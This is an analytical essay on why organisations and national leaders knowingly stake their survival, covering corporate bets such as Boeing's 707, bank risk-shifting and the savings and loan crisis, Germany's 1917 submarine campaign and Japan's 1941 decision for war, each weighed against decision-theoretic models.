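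Even the highest of these figures would probably not have ruined Boeing. Time put its 1953 profit at $20 million as well, and its order backlog at almost $2.5 billion. The plane also had two possible buyers. Boeing's previous airliner, the Stratocruiser, had lost $13.5 million, but sales of a military version more than made up for the loss.

Boeing made its larger bet in 1955, when Allen promised American Airlines the jetliner it wanted instead of the one Boeing had prepared to make (Useem, *20 That Made History*). By October 1957, the company was putting about $185 million into the plane, now called the 707. That was $36 million more than Boeing's 1956 net worth (Vella, *The selling of the 707*, 1957). A total loss could therefore have wiped out the shareholders, but it was no longer likely, since Pan American had ordered 20 of the planes in October 1955 (*Seven Oh Seven*, Smithsonian magazine).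 At $4.5 million each (Vella, 1957), that order alone came to $90 million.

Allen sounded confident in 1957, when he told Fortune, "This time we're in the commercial business to stay." He may have been more worried in private, but the minutes of the 1952 board meeting were still closed when Smithsonian magazine wrote about it. The directors clearly knew they were risking a great deal of money, but it is unproven whether they thought they were risking Boeing's existence.

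Spending a sum equal to its net worth doesn't always put a company's survival at risk. In 1955 the toy maker Mattel considered spending $500,000, its entire net worth, to sponsor a television show for a year. Ruth Handler, a co-founder, asked her finance chief whether the company would be broke if the sponsorship failed. "Not broke," he answered, "but badly bent," in Useem's account. Mattel was selling $5 million worth of toys a year, and that income would have continued.

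Boeing bet on an airliner again in 1966, when it launched the 747 on an order from Pan American. The plane could carry more than twice as many passengers as the 707, and Boeing built a new factory for it at Everett, Washington. Airlines nearly stopped ordering planes around 1970, and Boeing laid off more than half of its workers in the Seattle area. The company survived and went on making the 747 for half a century.

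IBM bet on the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. At the end of 1961, a group of executives recommended it in an 80-page report to the chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr. The plan would make every existing computer obsolete, including IBM's own. Fortune later called it a $5 billion gamble. IBM could have introduced the machines a few at a time, but Watson chose to launch all six computers and 44 accessories at once because he wanted a "tremendous splash". That took four years, five new factories and 65,000 more employees, and the rush of orders that followed nearly sank the company, according to Useem. Watson's remark shows ambition, but it doesn't show that he saw ruin as a serious possibility when he decided.

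In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price. The engine's carbon-fiber fan blades failed bird-strike tests, and costs rose far above the estimates. Because the price was fixed, Rolls-Royce had to bear most of the extra cost. It went into receivership on 4 February 1971, and the British government nationalized the aero-engine business to keep it running.

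The RB211 entered service in 1972, and later versions sold for decades. Rolls-Royce failed the way firms fail in Dutta and Radner's model, by running out of money, even though the project later paid off. Its directors had also lost much of their control, since the contract bound them to deliver the engine however much it cost to develop. But a company that agrees to a fixed price usually trusts its own cost estimates, so the RB211 looks more like a misjudged risk than a knowing bet on the company's survival.

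### What famous cases leave out

Fralich's study of bet-the-company decisions is, by its own description, the first review of the subject. It identifies four characteristics that distinguish these decisions from others, along with three types and four drivers. Its index terms include mergers, technology, competitive threat and hubris. A firm that gambles because a rival threatens it may have no safe choice, while one that gambles out of hubris probably does, and its leaders may not think they are gambling. Fralich notes that the paper offers no statistical evidence and that explaining how companies come to make these bets would require deeper case studies.

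A collection of well-known cases can greatly distort the success rate of betting the company. Suppose 100 firms make such a bet and 20 succeed. If business writers remember 90 percent of the winners but only 10 percent of the losers, their collection will contain 18 winners and 8 losers, and a reader will conclude that such bets succeed 69 percent of the time.

*Why Decisions Fail*, which draws on more than 400 decisions at businesses and similar organizations, reports that half failed. It adds that the true rate may be higher because people tend to cover up failures that escape publicity. The decisions were of all kinds, so this failure rate doesn't give the odds for bets on a company's survival.

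Comparisons are missing too. Even if most of the winners had bold leaders, we learn little unless we know how many of the losers did. To learn whether Boeing was right to build the 707, we would want to know what happened to similar military planemakers that never tried to sell a jetliner. Fortune's *The greatest business decisions of all time* (2012) includes the 707 and notes that the safe choice would have been to stick to defense work. But firms that make the safe choice and do reasonably well seldom appear on lists of great decisions.

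### When standing still is the greater danger

Refusing a risky bet can be safer over a few years but more dangerous over a few decades. Suppose a firm in a declining business faces an 8 percent chance of ruin every year. It could make a bet that carries an immediate 30 percent chance of ruin but cuts the yearly risk to 2 percent if it succeeds. The firm's chance of surviving two years is 85 percent without the bet and 67 percent with it. Its chance of surviving ten years is 43 percent without the bet and 57 percent with it. The bet is safer for any horizon beyond about five and a half years. Even then, waiting may be wise if the same bet will still be available later.

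Boeing was in a similar position in the 1950s. It faced no immediate threat, and Vella judged that the Air Force's need for its bombers and tankers was more likely to grow than to shrink. But Allen had good reason to fear dependence on one customer. When he took over in September 1945, according to Time, the government canceled $1.5 billion of Boeing's contracts in 60 days and the company laid off more than 38,000 workers. Many at Boeing still thought that selling to the government was fine, according to *707 is 60*, while others wanted a second set of customers for balance. Both sides had a case, so for Boeing the escape premise was true in the short run and doubtful in the long run.

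Intel had a stronger reason to move in 1985, because its main business, memory chips, was already in rapid decline. Its president, Andy Grove, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that a new boss would get Intel out of memory chips, and the company moved to microprocessors (Useem). Grove's question is a good way to test a claim that a company must change to survive, because a newcomer has no past decisions to defend.

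Leaders often claim that standing still is the greater danger, as some AI companies now do about their spending on computing power, and consultants supply figures that seem to support this. The consultancy BCG (2018), which sells advice on such changes, reported that only a third of companies facing disruption successfully make the transition, and that those that wait must make larger bets. But the other two-thirds include firms that closed, firms that were sold, and firms whose value stagnated or fell. The firm that declines to a value of 60 would count among them, even though it survives. BCG's figures therefore show that disruption is often bad for a company's value, but they don't show how often standing still destroys the company.

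The same confusion affects individual deals. In 2008 Dow Chemical agreed to pay $18.8 billion in cash for a maker of specialty chemicals. The management magazine strategy+business described the deal as the kind of bet with "life-or-death consequences" that many companies must make. Dow's chief executive, Andrew Liveris, justified the deal by saying it would make Dow less dependent on volatile, low-margin commodities and bring in products with better growth and margins. Those are reasons to expect a more valuable company, but they don't show that Dow, founded in 1897, would have died without the deal.

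Even a company that has to act can often choose a smaller risk. IBM could have introduced its computers gradually. When Time Warner agreed to merge with America Online in 2000, its chairman, Jerry Levin, turned down a collar, a clause that would have let Time Warner revisit the terms if America Online's shares fell below a set price. He later said he "wanted to make a statement" that he believed in the deal. America Online's shares soon fell by half, and Time Warner could not renegotiate (Useem). Changes in the media business may have justified a merger, but they didn't require Levin to refuse the collar.

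Managers' pay is another reason to be skeptical when they say that standing still is impossible. Stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, pay off if the shares rise enough and cost the executive nothing if they fall. Suppose the chief executive of the declining firm holds options that pay off only if the firm is worth more than 80. Standing still leaves it at 60 and makes the options worthless. A gamble with a 20 percent chance of making the firm worth 200, and otherwise nothing, is worth 40 on average. Shareholders should refuse it, but it's the executive's only chance of a payoff. *Swinging for the fences* (2007) found that chief executives with large holdings of options delivered more big losses than big gains. Options may not have caused all of this, since boards that want bold strategies may also grant more of them. Lenders can lose even more than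 shareholders from such gambles, because they bear part of the loss and get little of the gain.

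## Gambling for resurrection: when someone else bears the loss

Lenders bear part of the loss from such gambles because of limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners are not personally responsible for its debts. In a healthy company the rule hardly affects decisions, since the first losses fall on the owners. But once the owners' stake is nearly gone, further losses fall on the lenders, while the owners would still collect most of the gains. Economists call a bad bet made in that position gambling for resurrection.

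Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and debts of 100, all of them insured deposits. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the deposit insurer makes up the missing 5. The bank could instead make a bet with equal chances of leaving it with assets of 120 or 50.

| | Close today | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 95 | 120 | 50 | 85 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
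| Depositors receive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insurer pays | 5 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The bet lowers the bank's expected assets from 95 to 85 but raises the owners' expected stake from 0 to 10. The insurer's expected loss rises by 20, of which 10 goes to the owners and 10 is waste. Depositors get their money back either way, so they have no reason to object. Without insurance, they would bear the loss, because they could expect 95 if the bank closed today but only 75 if it made the bet.

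The owners of a healthy bank would refuse this bet. A bank with assets of 150 would end up with 175 or 105, and its owners' expected stake would fall from 50 to 40. With these numbers, owners gain from the bet whenever their stake is below 25. Even the owners of a bank with assets of 110, which can pay all its debts, would want to bet, because it would raise their expected stake from 10 to 17.5.

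The bank with assets of 95 can't pay its debts, so it will probably close if it does nothing. The escape premise is false for that bank, and even managers who cared only about its survival might gamble. The bank with assets of 110 could survive by doing nothing. Its owners want to gamble because they have too little left to lose, so the stake premise is false for them.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling published an early model of this incentive in 1976. The incentive is now called risk-shifting, because the owners shift risk onto the lenders. A similar problem discourages owners from rescuing a failing firm. If the owners of the bank with assets of 95 put in 10 of new money, its assets would rise to 105 and their stake would be worth 5. They would lose 5 of the 10 they put in, and the insurer would save 5.

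Lenders who understand this can charge more or set loan conditions that limit what the firm may do. Insured depositors have little reason to do either. Banks also borrow far more heavily than other firms. In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) report that the debts of American banks averaged more than 90 percent of their assets, against 52 percent in a sample of nonfinancial firms. If risk-shifting is a serious problem anywhere, it should therefore be one in failing banks.

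### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations are the standard example. They took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at interest rates fixed for decades. When market rates soared around 1980, many of them had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. Many became insolvent, but regulators let them stay open, and deposit insurance kept deposits coming in. Some then moved into riskier lending, such as loans on commercial property.

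The economists George Benston and George Kaufman, whom Ben-David and colleagues quote, described how "zombie" associations paid above-market rates to attract deposits and charged below-market rates on loans, which made it hard for solvent competitors to earn a profit. If Keeley was right about charter value, lower profits also left those competitors with less to protect, so one firm's gamble could make its rivals less careful too.

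Between 1988 and 1990, 1,351 American banks and savings institutions failed. Taxpayers bore most of the cost of the savings and loan failures. Congress believed that gambling for resurrection had played a large part, and in 1991 it passed a law requiring regulators to restrict weak banks early and close them before they cost the insurance fund much.

The crisis is weaker evidence of gambling than its fame suggests. Many associations were insolvent before they made any risky loans, so their failure doesn't prove that they gambled. George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in 1993 that some owners had looted their firms instead of gambling, paying themselves more than the firms were worth and leaving the government with the debts. Looters, unlike gamblers, don't need the firm to recover, but the stake premise is false for both.

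### Most distressed banks cut their risks

Ben-David and colleagues studied what failing banks usually do, using the quarterly reports of American commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014, periods that each include a banking crisis. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both its capital as a share of its assets and a score that compares its capital and earnings with how much its earnings fluctuate. Distressed banks were roughly ten times as likely as the average bank to fail within three years.

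On average, these banks reduced their borrowing and risk, even though the owners' incentives in the example favored increasing both. Over the following year, a distressed bank raised its capital by about 0.8 percent of its assets compared with other banks, a large increase given that capital averaged only 4.3 percent of assets in the first period and 5.7 percent in the second. In the first period, distressed banks also shrank their assets by about 8 percent and their deposits by about 9 percent, and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. They cut dividends by a quarter or more in both periods. Their earnings also became steadier, and they lent less to their own executives.

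The researchers found that distressed banks without government support raised their capital less during the 2008 crisis, by only about 0.3 percent of assets, but they did so while losing money.

Several pressures may explain why the banks didn't gamble. Managers often lose their jobs when a firm fails, so they may be more careful than shareholders would like. Customers and uninsured lenders can leave a bank that looks reckless, and regulators can intervene. Most of the new capital came from parent companies, which often had other businesses and a reputation to protect. Regulation doesn't seem to explain everything, because the results hold when the study excludes the banks constrained by the 1991 law. In an abstract revised in December 2025, Ben-David and colleagues report that the banks reduced their borrowing by similar amounts in both periods, despite large differences in regulation. They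 conclude that economic forces beyond the formal rules push managers to cut back.

The average bank can become safer even if a few large banks gamble. Suppose there are 100 distressed banks. Ninety-five have assets of $1 billion each and cut their risks, while the other five have $100 billion each and gamble. The average bank has become safer, but 84 percent of the assets are in banks that are gambling. Ben-David and colleagues consider it likely that some distressed banks did take more risk. They found that larger distressed banks reduced their borrowing less in both periods. In the second period, however, banks with more than $50 billion in assets reduced theirs by more than that pattern would predict, so there is no sign that the very largest banks were gambling. The study did not cover investment banks such as Lehman Brothers.

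Another worry is that banks that gambled and lost may have disappeared before the year was over. The researchers therefore looked at changes over a single quarter, when fewer banks had time to fail, and found similar results. Banks that later failed had mostly been shrinking too. One exception, which fits the zombie story, is that between 1985 and 1994 distressed banks that went on to fail paid higher deposit rates than those that survived. The failing banks may have been raising money for a last gamble, or depositors may have demanded more from banks they distrusted.

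Other studies have had different results. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen studied listed American banks between 1993 and 2014 and concluded that banks whose share price had slumped tended to take more risk. The choice of measure may matter, because Ben-David and colleagues no longer found a clear reduction in borrowing when they defined distress by the market value of a bank's shares. In Iceland, Baldursson and Portes found that banks refinanced loans to their own owners after markets turned in August 2007.

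The savings and loan story and the results for commercial banks can both be true, because the study doesn't cover savings and loan associations, many of which stayed open for years after their capital was gone. Most of the distressed banks in the study still had some capital, and probably a business worth saving. Organizations in trouble therefore don't usually seem to gamble for resurrection. The danger seems to exist mainly in those that have already lost almost everything and that nobody has closed.

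### Leaders who are losing a war

National leaders at war can be in a similar position to the owners of a failing bank. A leader who will lose office if the war ends today would also lose it after a worse defeat, so the additional losses fall on soldiers and taxpayers. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied this idea to foreign intervention, where a head of state usually knows much more than the public. Citizens who can't tell whether a war was a good idea may judge the leader by its result. The threat of removal can discourage leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on.

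Goemans and Fey (2008) showed in *Risky but Rational* that this can happen even when everybody is equally well informed. In their model, a leader needs the support of more than half of a group, and each member is more likely to give it the better the war turns out. If the group has 100 members and the expected result of the war gives each a 40 percent chance of supporting the leader, the leader has about a 2 percent chance of keeping a majority. A risky strategy might raise each member's chance of support to 60 percent if it works and lower it to 20 percent if it fails. If success and failure are equally likely, the strategy leaves the average result of the war unchanged but raises the leader's chance of staying in office to about 49 percent.

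The same leader would be cautious when winning. If each person already had a 60 percent chance of supporting the leader, the leader would keep a majority about 97 percent of the time. A gamble with equal odds of changing each person's chance to 40 or 80 percent would cut that figure to about 51 percent. Leaders in the model therefore gamble because they want to keep their jobs and a small change in the war's result can decide whether they do, not because they enjoy risk.

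### Germany's submarine gamble

Goemans and Fey use this model to explain Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. Germany had tried it twice before and backed down when the United States and other neutrals protested.

By late 1916 Germany's offensive at Verdun had failed, and the navy, the army and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, all doubted that the country could hold out much longer. Yet Germany had increased its demands, when a government that expects to do badly would normally settle for less. Goemans and Fey trace this to politics at home. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the landowners and industrialists who supported the old order didn't want to share power with them. They hoped to reward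 workers instead with conquered land for German settlers and with payments from defeated enemies that would keep taxes down. As the war's toll grew, so did the reward that Germany's rulers thought they needed to offer. Generals and industrialists warned that an "insufficient peace" would bring down the monarchy.

Britain wasn't offering anything close to that. On 19 December 1916 the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The main guarantee he had in mind was the removal of the Prussian military caste, which included the men in Berlin who would have to accept the terms. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and knew about the submarine threat, but they expected to win the war and could reward their own working class by extending the vote, which they did in 1918. In Goemans and Fey's account, they preferred to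 risk a German gamble rather than offer terms generous enough to prevent one.

On 9 January, the Kaiser and his political and military leaders approved the campaign, which would begin on 1 February. The record shows that they understood the danger. Karl Helfferich, the interior secretary, had warned in August 1916 that he saw "nothing but catastrophe" if Germany used the submarines then. Bethmann called the campaign a "throw of the dice, for which stakes truly are the existence of Germany". On 8 January, Paul von Hindenburg, who headed the army, met his deputy Erich Ludendorff and Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, and summed up their position: "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions."

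These statements are better evidence than Ludendorff's claim in 1919 that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war lasted, because by then he had reason to present the gamble as unavoidable. In an account also published in 1919, Ottokar Czernin, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, described Bethmann asking where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong. According to Czernin, the admirals replied by asking where it would be in the autumn without the submarines, when exhaustion would force it to beg for peace.

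Bethmann also had a personal reason to give way. On 20 December a member of parliament, Hans Peter Hanssen, wrote in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose office unless he yielded. Bethmann yielded, but lost office anyway the following July. The United States declared war in April 1917, Britain held out, and Germany asked for an armistice in the autumn of 1918.

The decision counts as knowingly risking ruin, at least for the monarchy, which did not survive the defeat. It is less clear that the leaders' private stakes explain it. Even a chancellor who cared only about the country might have chosen the submarines if he thought Germany was certain to lose slowly without them. In that case the problem was the belief that the submarines offered an escape, and the leaders' fear for their own positions made little difference. The navy had also promised that Britain would be ready to negotiate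 before American help could arrive. Ludendorff doubted the submarines would bring Britain to its knees, but he hoped they would produce a "sensible peace".

Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign made the result more uncertain without making it better on average. They can't measure that average, though, and they assume in their model that a gamble leaves it unchanged. Their claim that the old order refused to consider reform also needs some qualification. In April 1917, the Kaiser promised to change Prussia's unequal voting system after the war. Although he did so three months after the decision, his promise suggests that reform was conceivable.

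Ransom's *Gambling on War* (2018) uses prospect theory, a psychological theory, to explain the risks that leaders took in the First World War. According to the theory, people who see themselves as losing will take chances they would otherwise refuse. Even leaders whose own positions were safe would then have made much the same gamble in January 1917. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare leaders who were losing equally badly but differed in how much they personally had to fear. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that a single case, which they chose for its importance, can't replace a test on many wars.

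### What happens to leaders after a defeat

Leaders have good reason to think they will lose power if they lose a war. In *War and the Fate of Regimes*, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) examined every country's participation in international wars from 1816 to 1975 to see when wars lead to the violent overthrow of a regime. Goemans and Fey cite this work and several later studies as showing that a war's outcome can affect whether leaders stay in power.

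The First World War was an extreme example. Russia, Bulgaria, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire were all defeated, and a monarch in each lost the throne between 1917 and 1922. The Bolsheviks shot the former Russian emperor, Nicholas II, and his family. The German and Austrian emperors went into exile. But Ludendorff and Hindenburg, the two generals who had pressed hardest for the submarines, did much better. Ludendorff fled to Sweden and was back in German politics within a few years, and voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925.

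Harsher punishment for defeat may make leaders more careful before a war starts, but not necessarily once they are losing. A losing leader's choice depends on how much worse a heavy defeat would be for the leader than a poor settlement. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100, a safe retirement at 0 and execution at −200. The leader can accept a poor settlement now or fight on with a 20 percent chance of victory.

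| Leader's fate after a poor settlement | Leader's fate after a heavy defeat | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Retirement | 0 | 20 | Fight on |
| Retirement | Execution | 0 | −140 | Settle |
| Execution | Execution | −200 | −140 | Fight on |

A leader who expects to be executed whether they settle or lose has an enormous personal stake in the war but no reason to stop, because settling offers no safety. A leader who can retire comfortably after any defeat also fights on, but has little personal stake in the outcome.

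In Goemans and Fey's account, Germany's rulers most resembled a leader who expects the worst whether he settles or is defeated. They feared that even a moderate peace would bring a revolution that threatened their privileges and perhaps their lives. If they were right, a credible promise of a safe retirement after a settlement might have restrained them more than the threat of a worse defeat. Lloyd George's terms of December 1916 offered no such promise.

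## Going to war against the odds: Japan in 1941 and fleets sent to be sunk

In December 1941, Japan's leaders chose to start a war against a country whose economy was more than four times as large as theirs, whereas Germany's leaders were already losing a war when they sent out the submarines in 1917. Japan surrendered in 1945, and an American-led occupation ran the country until 1952. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, calls the story a "drama of national suicide" and notes that few decisions in history are as well documented.

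### From the oil embargo to Pearl Harbor

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and depended on the United States, Britain and the Netherlands for oil. On 2 July 1941, at a conference attended by Emperor Hirohito, Japan's leaders decided to expand into Southeast Asia, even at the risk of war with Britain and America. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina later that month. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations. The British and Dutch supported him, and Japan could no longer buy the oil it needed. This took the Japanese government and high command completely by surprise, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar history that draws on Japanese records.

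From then on Japan lived off its reserves. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the Planning Board that coordinated the war economy, believed Japan would collapse within two years because of the blockade. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. According to Morton, Nagano advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States.

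In late October the Planning Board forecast the oil supply for a war beginning in early December. The consumption figures below follow from its other numbers.

| Millions of tons | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 8.40 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| Production in the conquered south | 0.85 | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Implied consumption | 6.70 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Stock at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

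The 150,000 tons left at the end of the second year would have lasted 11 days at that year's rate of consumption. But waiting looked worse, because the Board expected that if the war began in March instead, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year and Japan would have to stop fighting.

In October 2025 the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published a statement saying that two official bodies had predicted defeat before the war. They were the Total War Research Institute, which the cabinet had set up, and the Akimaru Agency, which belonged to the army ministry. Morton instead describes the Institute as the source of studies that gave impetus to the plan of attack. Both accounts can be true, because the studies he describes covered only the next six months, and planners could expect success in that period while still expecting to lose the war.

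The emperor had doubts too. On 5 September he asked the army's chief of staff, Gen Sugiyama, how long a war with the United States would last. Sugiyama said operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. The emperor reminded him that he had promised to finish the war in China in one month, and that war had now lasted four years. Sugiyama blamed the size of China's interior, and the emperor replied that the Pacific was boundless. Nagano then came to Sugiyama's aid by comparing Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation. The operation might be extremely dangerous, but it offered some hope of saving the patient's life.

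This account comes from *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* (Konoye, 1946). Fumimaro Konoye was prime minister at the time and had good reason to present himself as the cautious one. But he said he finished the memoir by March 1942. If so, he wrote it while Japan was still winning, when warnings about the war would have done him little credit.

The next day another conference before the emperor set early October as the limit for negotiations. Later that month the two chiefs of staff demanded a decision by 15 October, arguing that each day's delay put Japan at a greater disadvantage. The main obstacle to an agreement was the American demand that Japan withdraw its troops from China. On 12 October Konoye proposed to accept the demand formally while conceding as little as possible in practice. The war minister, General Hideki Tojo, answered that stationing troops in China "means the life of the Army"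 and that he could make no concessions. The archive JACAR holds the army's record of the meeting, and its summary also describes Konoye and the foreign minister suggesting withdrawal and Tojo strongly opposing it.

Konoye resigned four days later, and Tojo succeeded him with instructions from the emperor to reconsider everything. After a week of meetings, the new cabinet reached much the same decision as the old one. On 5 November, another conference agreed to attack in early December unless negotiations succeeded first. Tojo admitted that a long war would not be to Japan's advantage, but said Japan would have to submit to the United States if nothing changed. On 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, said Japan was certain to win the first phase but would find a long war extremely difficult because it couldn't stockpile enough materials. He still consented to war because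 he saw no alternative.

These statements are good evidence that the decision-makers knew the risk. Japan's leaders also had some idea of how the country might survive, which was to seize the oil fields, defend a ring of island bases around them and negotiate from there. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* reproduces a plan of 13 November to seek peace after events Japan had little control over, such as the collapse of Britain or the end of the war between Germany and the Soviet Union.

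### Quotations to be careful with

Tojo's best-known remark is that a man must sometimes leap with his eyes closed from the veranda of Kiyomizu, a temple in Kyoto. The only record of the exchange is Konoye's memoir. In its English translation, Tojo says that a man must sometimes "risk his life in one leap." Konoye writes that he told Tojo someone responsible for a hundred million people can't take such a risk. Tojo's statement on 1 December that Japan stood on the threshold of progress or collapse is weaker evidence than Hara's remarks at the same meeting, because it comes from Tojo's testimony at his war crimes trial.

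The most doubtful quotations are those attributed to Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet and did not attend the conferences of 5 November and 1 December. No document from his lifetime contains the line about waking a sleeping giant, which became famous through the 1970 film *Tora! Tora! Tora!* In January 1941 he did write about dictating peace in the White House, but he meant it as a warning that nothing less would win the war, and he asked whether the politicians who talked so lightly of war were ready for the sacrifices. Wartime propagandists dropped the question and presented the rest as a boast. His prediction that he could run wild for six months or a year, but had no confidence after that, rests on Konoye's recollection of a talk in 1940.

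Yamamoto's actions are better documented. In secret war games in September 1941, naval officers tested his plan to attack Pearl Harbor. According to *Operational Plans of the Japanese Navy against the United States*, they concluded that they had an even chance of finding the main American fleet there, and that Japan would probably lose two or three aircraft carriers in a successful attack. Yamamoto threatened to resign if the navy rejected the plan, and the navy gave in. He seems to have thought that the war was a bad idea, but that attacking Pearl Harbor was the least bad way to fight it.

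### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is preventive war, in which a state that expects to grow weaker fights while it still has a chance. Suppose Japan's leaders thought they had a 30 percent chance of a tolerable peace if they fought in December 1941, and a 10 percent chance a year later. If they also believed that they would eventually have to fight or surrender, they should fight at once, even at those odds. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, calls this a commitment problem, because the side that is gaining strength can't convincingly promise not to use that strength later.

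But over a longer period Japan was rising. Its economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, and a rising state would normally do better to wait. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains why a weak state might fight anyway. In its model, a stronger state can take part of what the weaker one produces, for example through tariffs or sanctions, and can't commit to refrain from doing so. The share the weaker state keeps depends on its military strength, so it invests less than it otherwise would.

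Suppose that investing an amount I produces 20√I. A state that keeps everything it produces invests 100 and produces 200, a surplus of 100. If it can keep only 30 percent, it invests 9 and produces 60, which leaves the two states a surplus of 51 to share, so peace wastes 49. If it could keep 60 percent, it would invest 36 and peace would waste only 16. Weakness makes a state less likely to win a war, but it also makes peace more wasteful, and in the model war breaks out when that waste exceeds the combined cost of fighting to the two states.

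A second explanation comes from prospect theory, which Ransom applied to the First World War. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published the theory in 1979, argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have or feel entitled to. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, but each further loss hurts less than the one before, so they will gamble to avoid a certain loss. In one experiment, 80 percent of subjects preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble, although it cost more on average.

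To apply this to Japan, suppose a gain of x feels like √x and a loss of x feels like −2√x. Withdrawing from China is a certain loss of 60, while war brings a 70 percent chance of losing 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing nothing. Withdrawal feels like −15.5 and war like −14, so the leader chooses war, even though its average loss is 70, compared with 60 for withdrawal. For a leader who has already accepted the loss of China, withdrawal is no further loss, while war offers a 30 percent chance of gaining 60 and a 70 percent chance of losing another 40. War then feels like −6.5, so this leader chooses peace.

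The third explanation is that neither the army nor the navy would be the first to say no to war. Before the meeting of 12 October, a senior navy official told the cabinet secretary that the navy wanted to avoid war but couldn't say so openly. At the meeting the navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, left the decision to Konoye. Two days later an army official, Akira Muto, asked the navy to say plainly that it did not want war, which he said would allow the army to control its own people. The navy replied that it could say only that the decision was up to the prime minister. That night Tojo sent word that he too would have to think again if Oikawa spoke clearly.

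The navy's silence is understandable. It had long treated the United States as its main potential enemy, while the army prepared to fight Russia. If the navy had admitted that it couldn't fight America, it would probably have had trouble defending its share of money and steel.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each party loses 10 if there is a war, and one objection is enough to prevent it, but anyone who objects loses 4 in standing. Each party would rather object than have a war, but would most like someone else to object. With two parties, in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each stays silent 40 percent of the time, which gives a 16 percent chance of a war that neither wants. With three parties, such as the army, the navy and the prime minister, the chance rises to 25 percent.

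| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| War before decline, or because a stronger state blocks growth | Leaders tie the date of the war to supplies and the balance of forces, and would call it off if the pressure ended |
| Prospect theory | Leaders treat concessions as losses and accept worse odds to avoid them |
| Rivalry between army and navy | Leaders doubt the war in private, support it in public and pass the decision to each other |

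### What the evidence decides

Fear of decline explains the timing best. Japan's leaders set their deadlines based on calculations about oil, weather and American rearmament, and the carriers that sailed for Hawaii had orders to turn back if the negotiations succeeded. Monteiro and Debs' economic explanation fits the evidence less well. The embargo blocked Japan's access to resources, but Roosevelt imposed it in response to Japan's advance, and in their recorded arguments the leaders talked more about oil for the war and the army's position in China than about long-run growth. Monteiro and Debs themselves say that economic motives were only part of the cause.

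But Japan could probably have slowed or even ended its decline by leaving China. Tojo gave Konoye two reasons for refusing. One was that the United States would answer any concession with harsher demands, which is the commitment problem in practice. The other was the army's fighting spirit. Hara said on 1 December that further concessions would wipe out what Japan had gained from its war with China in 1894, the kind of remark prospect theory would predict. Konoye, who had the same information, told Tojo that a nation that wants to develop greatly must sometimes fall back.

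*A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (Levi and Whyte, 1997) analyzed transcripts of the 1941 deliberations and found results consistent with prospect theory. The transcripts are better evidence than a reference point that a historian chooses afterward, since almost any reckless decision will fit the theory if the historian picks the right reference point. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025) applies the theory to the army alone, which seems sensible because Japan as a whole had no single reference point and the army had the most to lose from withdrawal.

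Rivalry explains why widespread doubts had so little effect, but it probably didn't cause the war alone. Tojo's cabinet still chose war despite a fresh start and a new navy minister. Tojo's offer to reconsider also carried little risk for him if he expected the navy to stay silent.

The oil forecasts suggest that politics also influenced the numbers. Konoye writes that the Planning Board told his government that new synthetic oil plants could produce 4 million tons by the end of 1944. The Board expected conquest to yield at most 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second. Under Tojo, it raised its forecasts for conquest to 850,000 and 2.6 million tons, and Suzuki said that Japan could not make enough synthetic oil. The earlier figures come only from Konoye, but if he reported them correctly, the forecasts became more favorable to war as war became more likely. Suzuki had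 also told Konoye that starting a war was a matter of domestic politics.

The embargo probably forced a decision in 1941, and Japan's leaders probably chose war mainly because they would not accept the loss of China. On 29 November Konoye asked why Japan couldn't go on without trade and without war. Tojo answered that the result would be gradual exhaustion. Unlike Konoye, he did not believe that declining the war would leave Japan safer.

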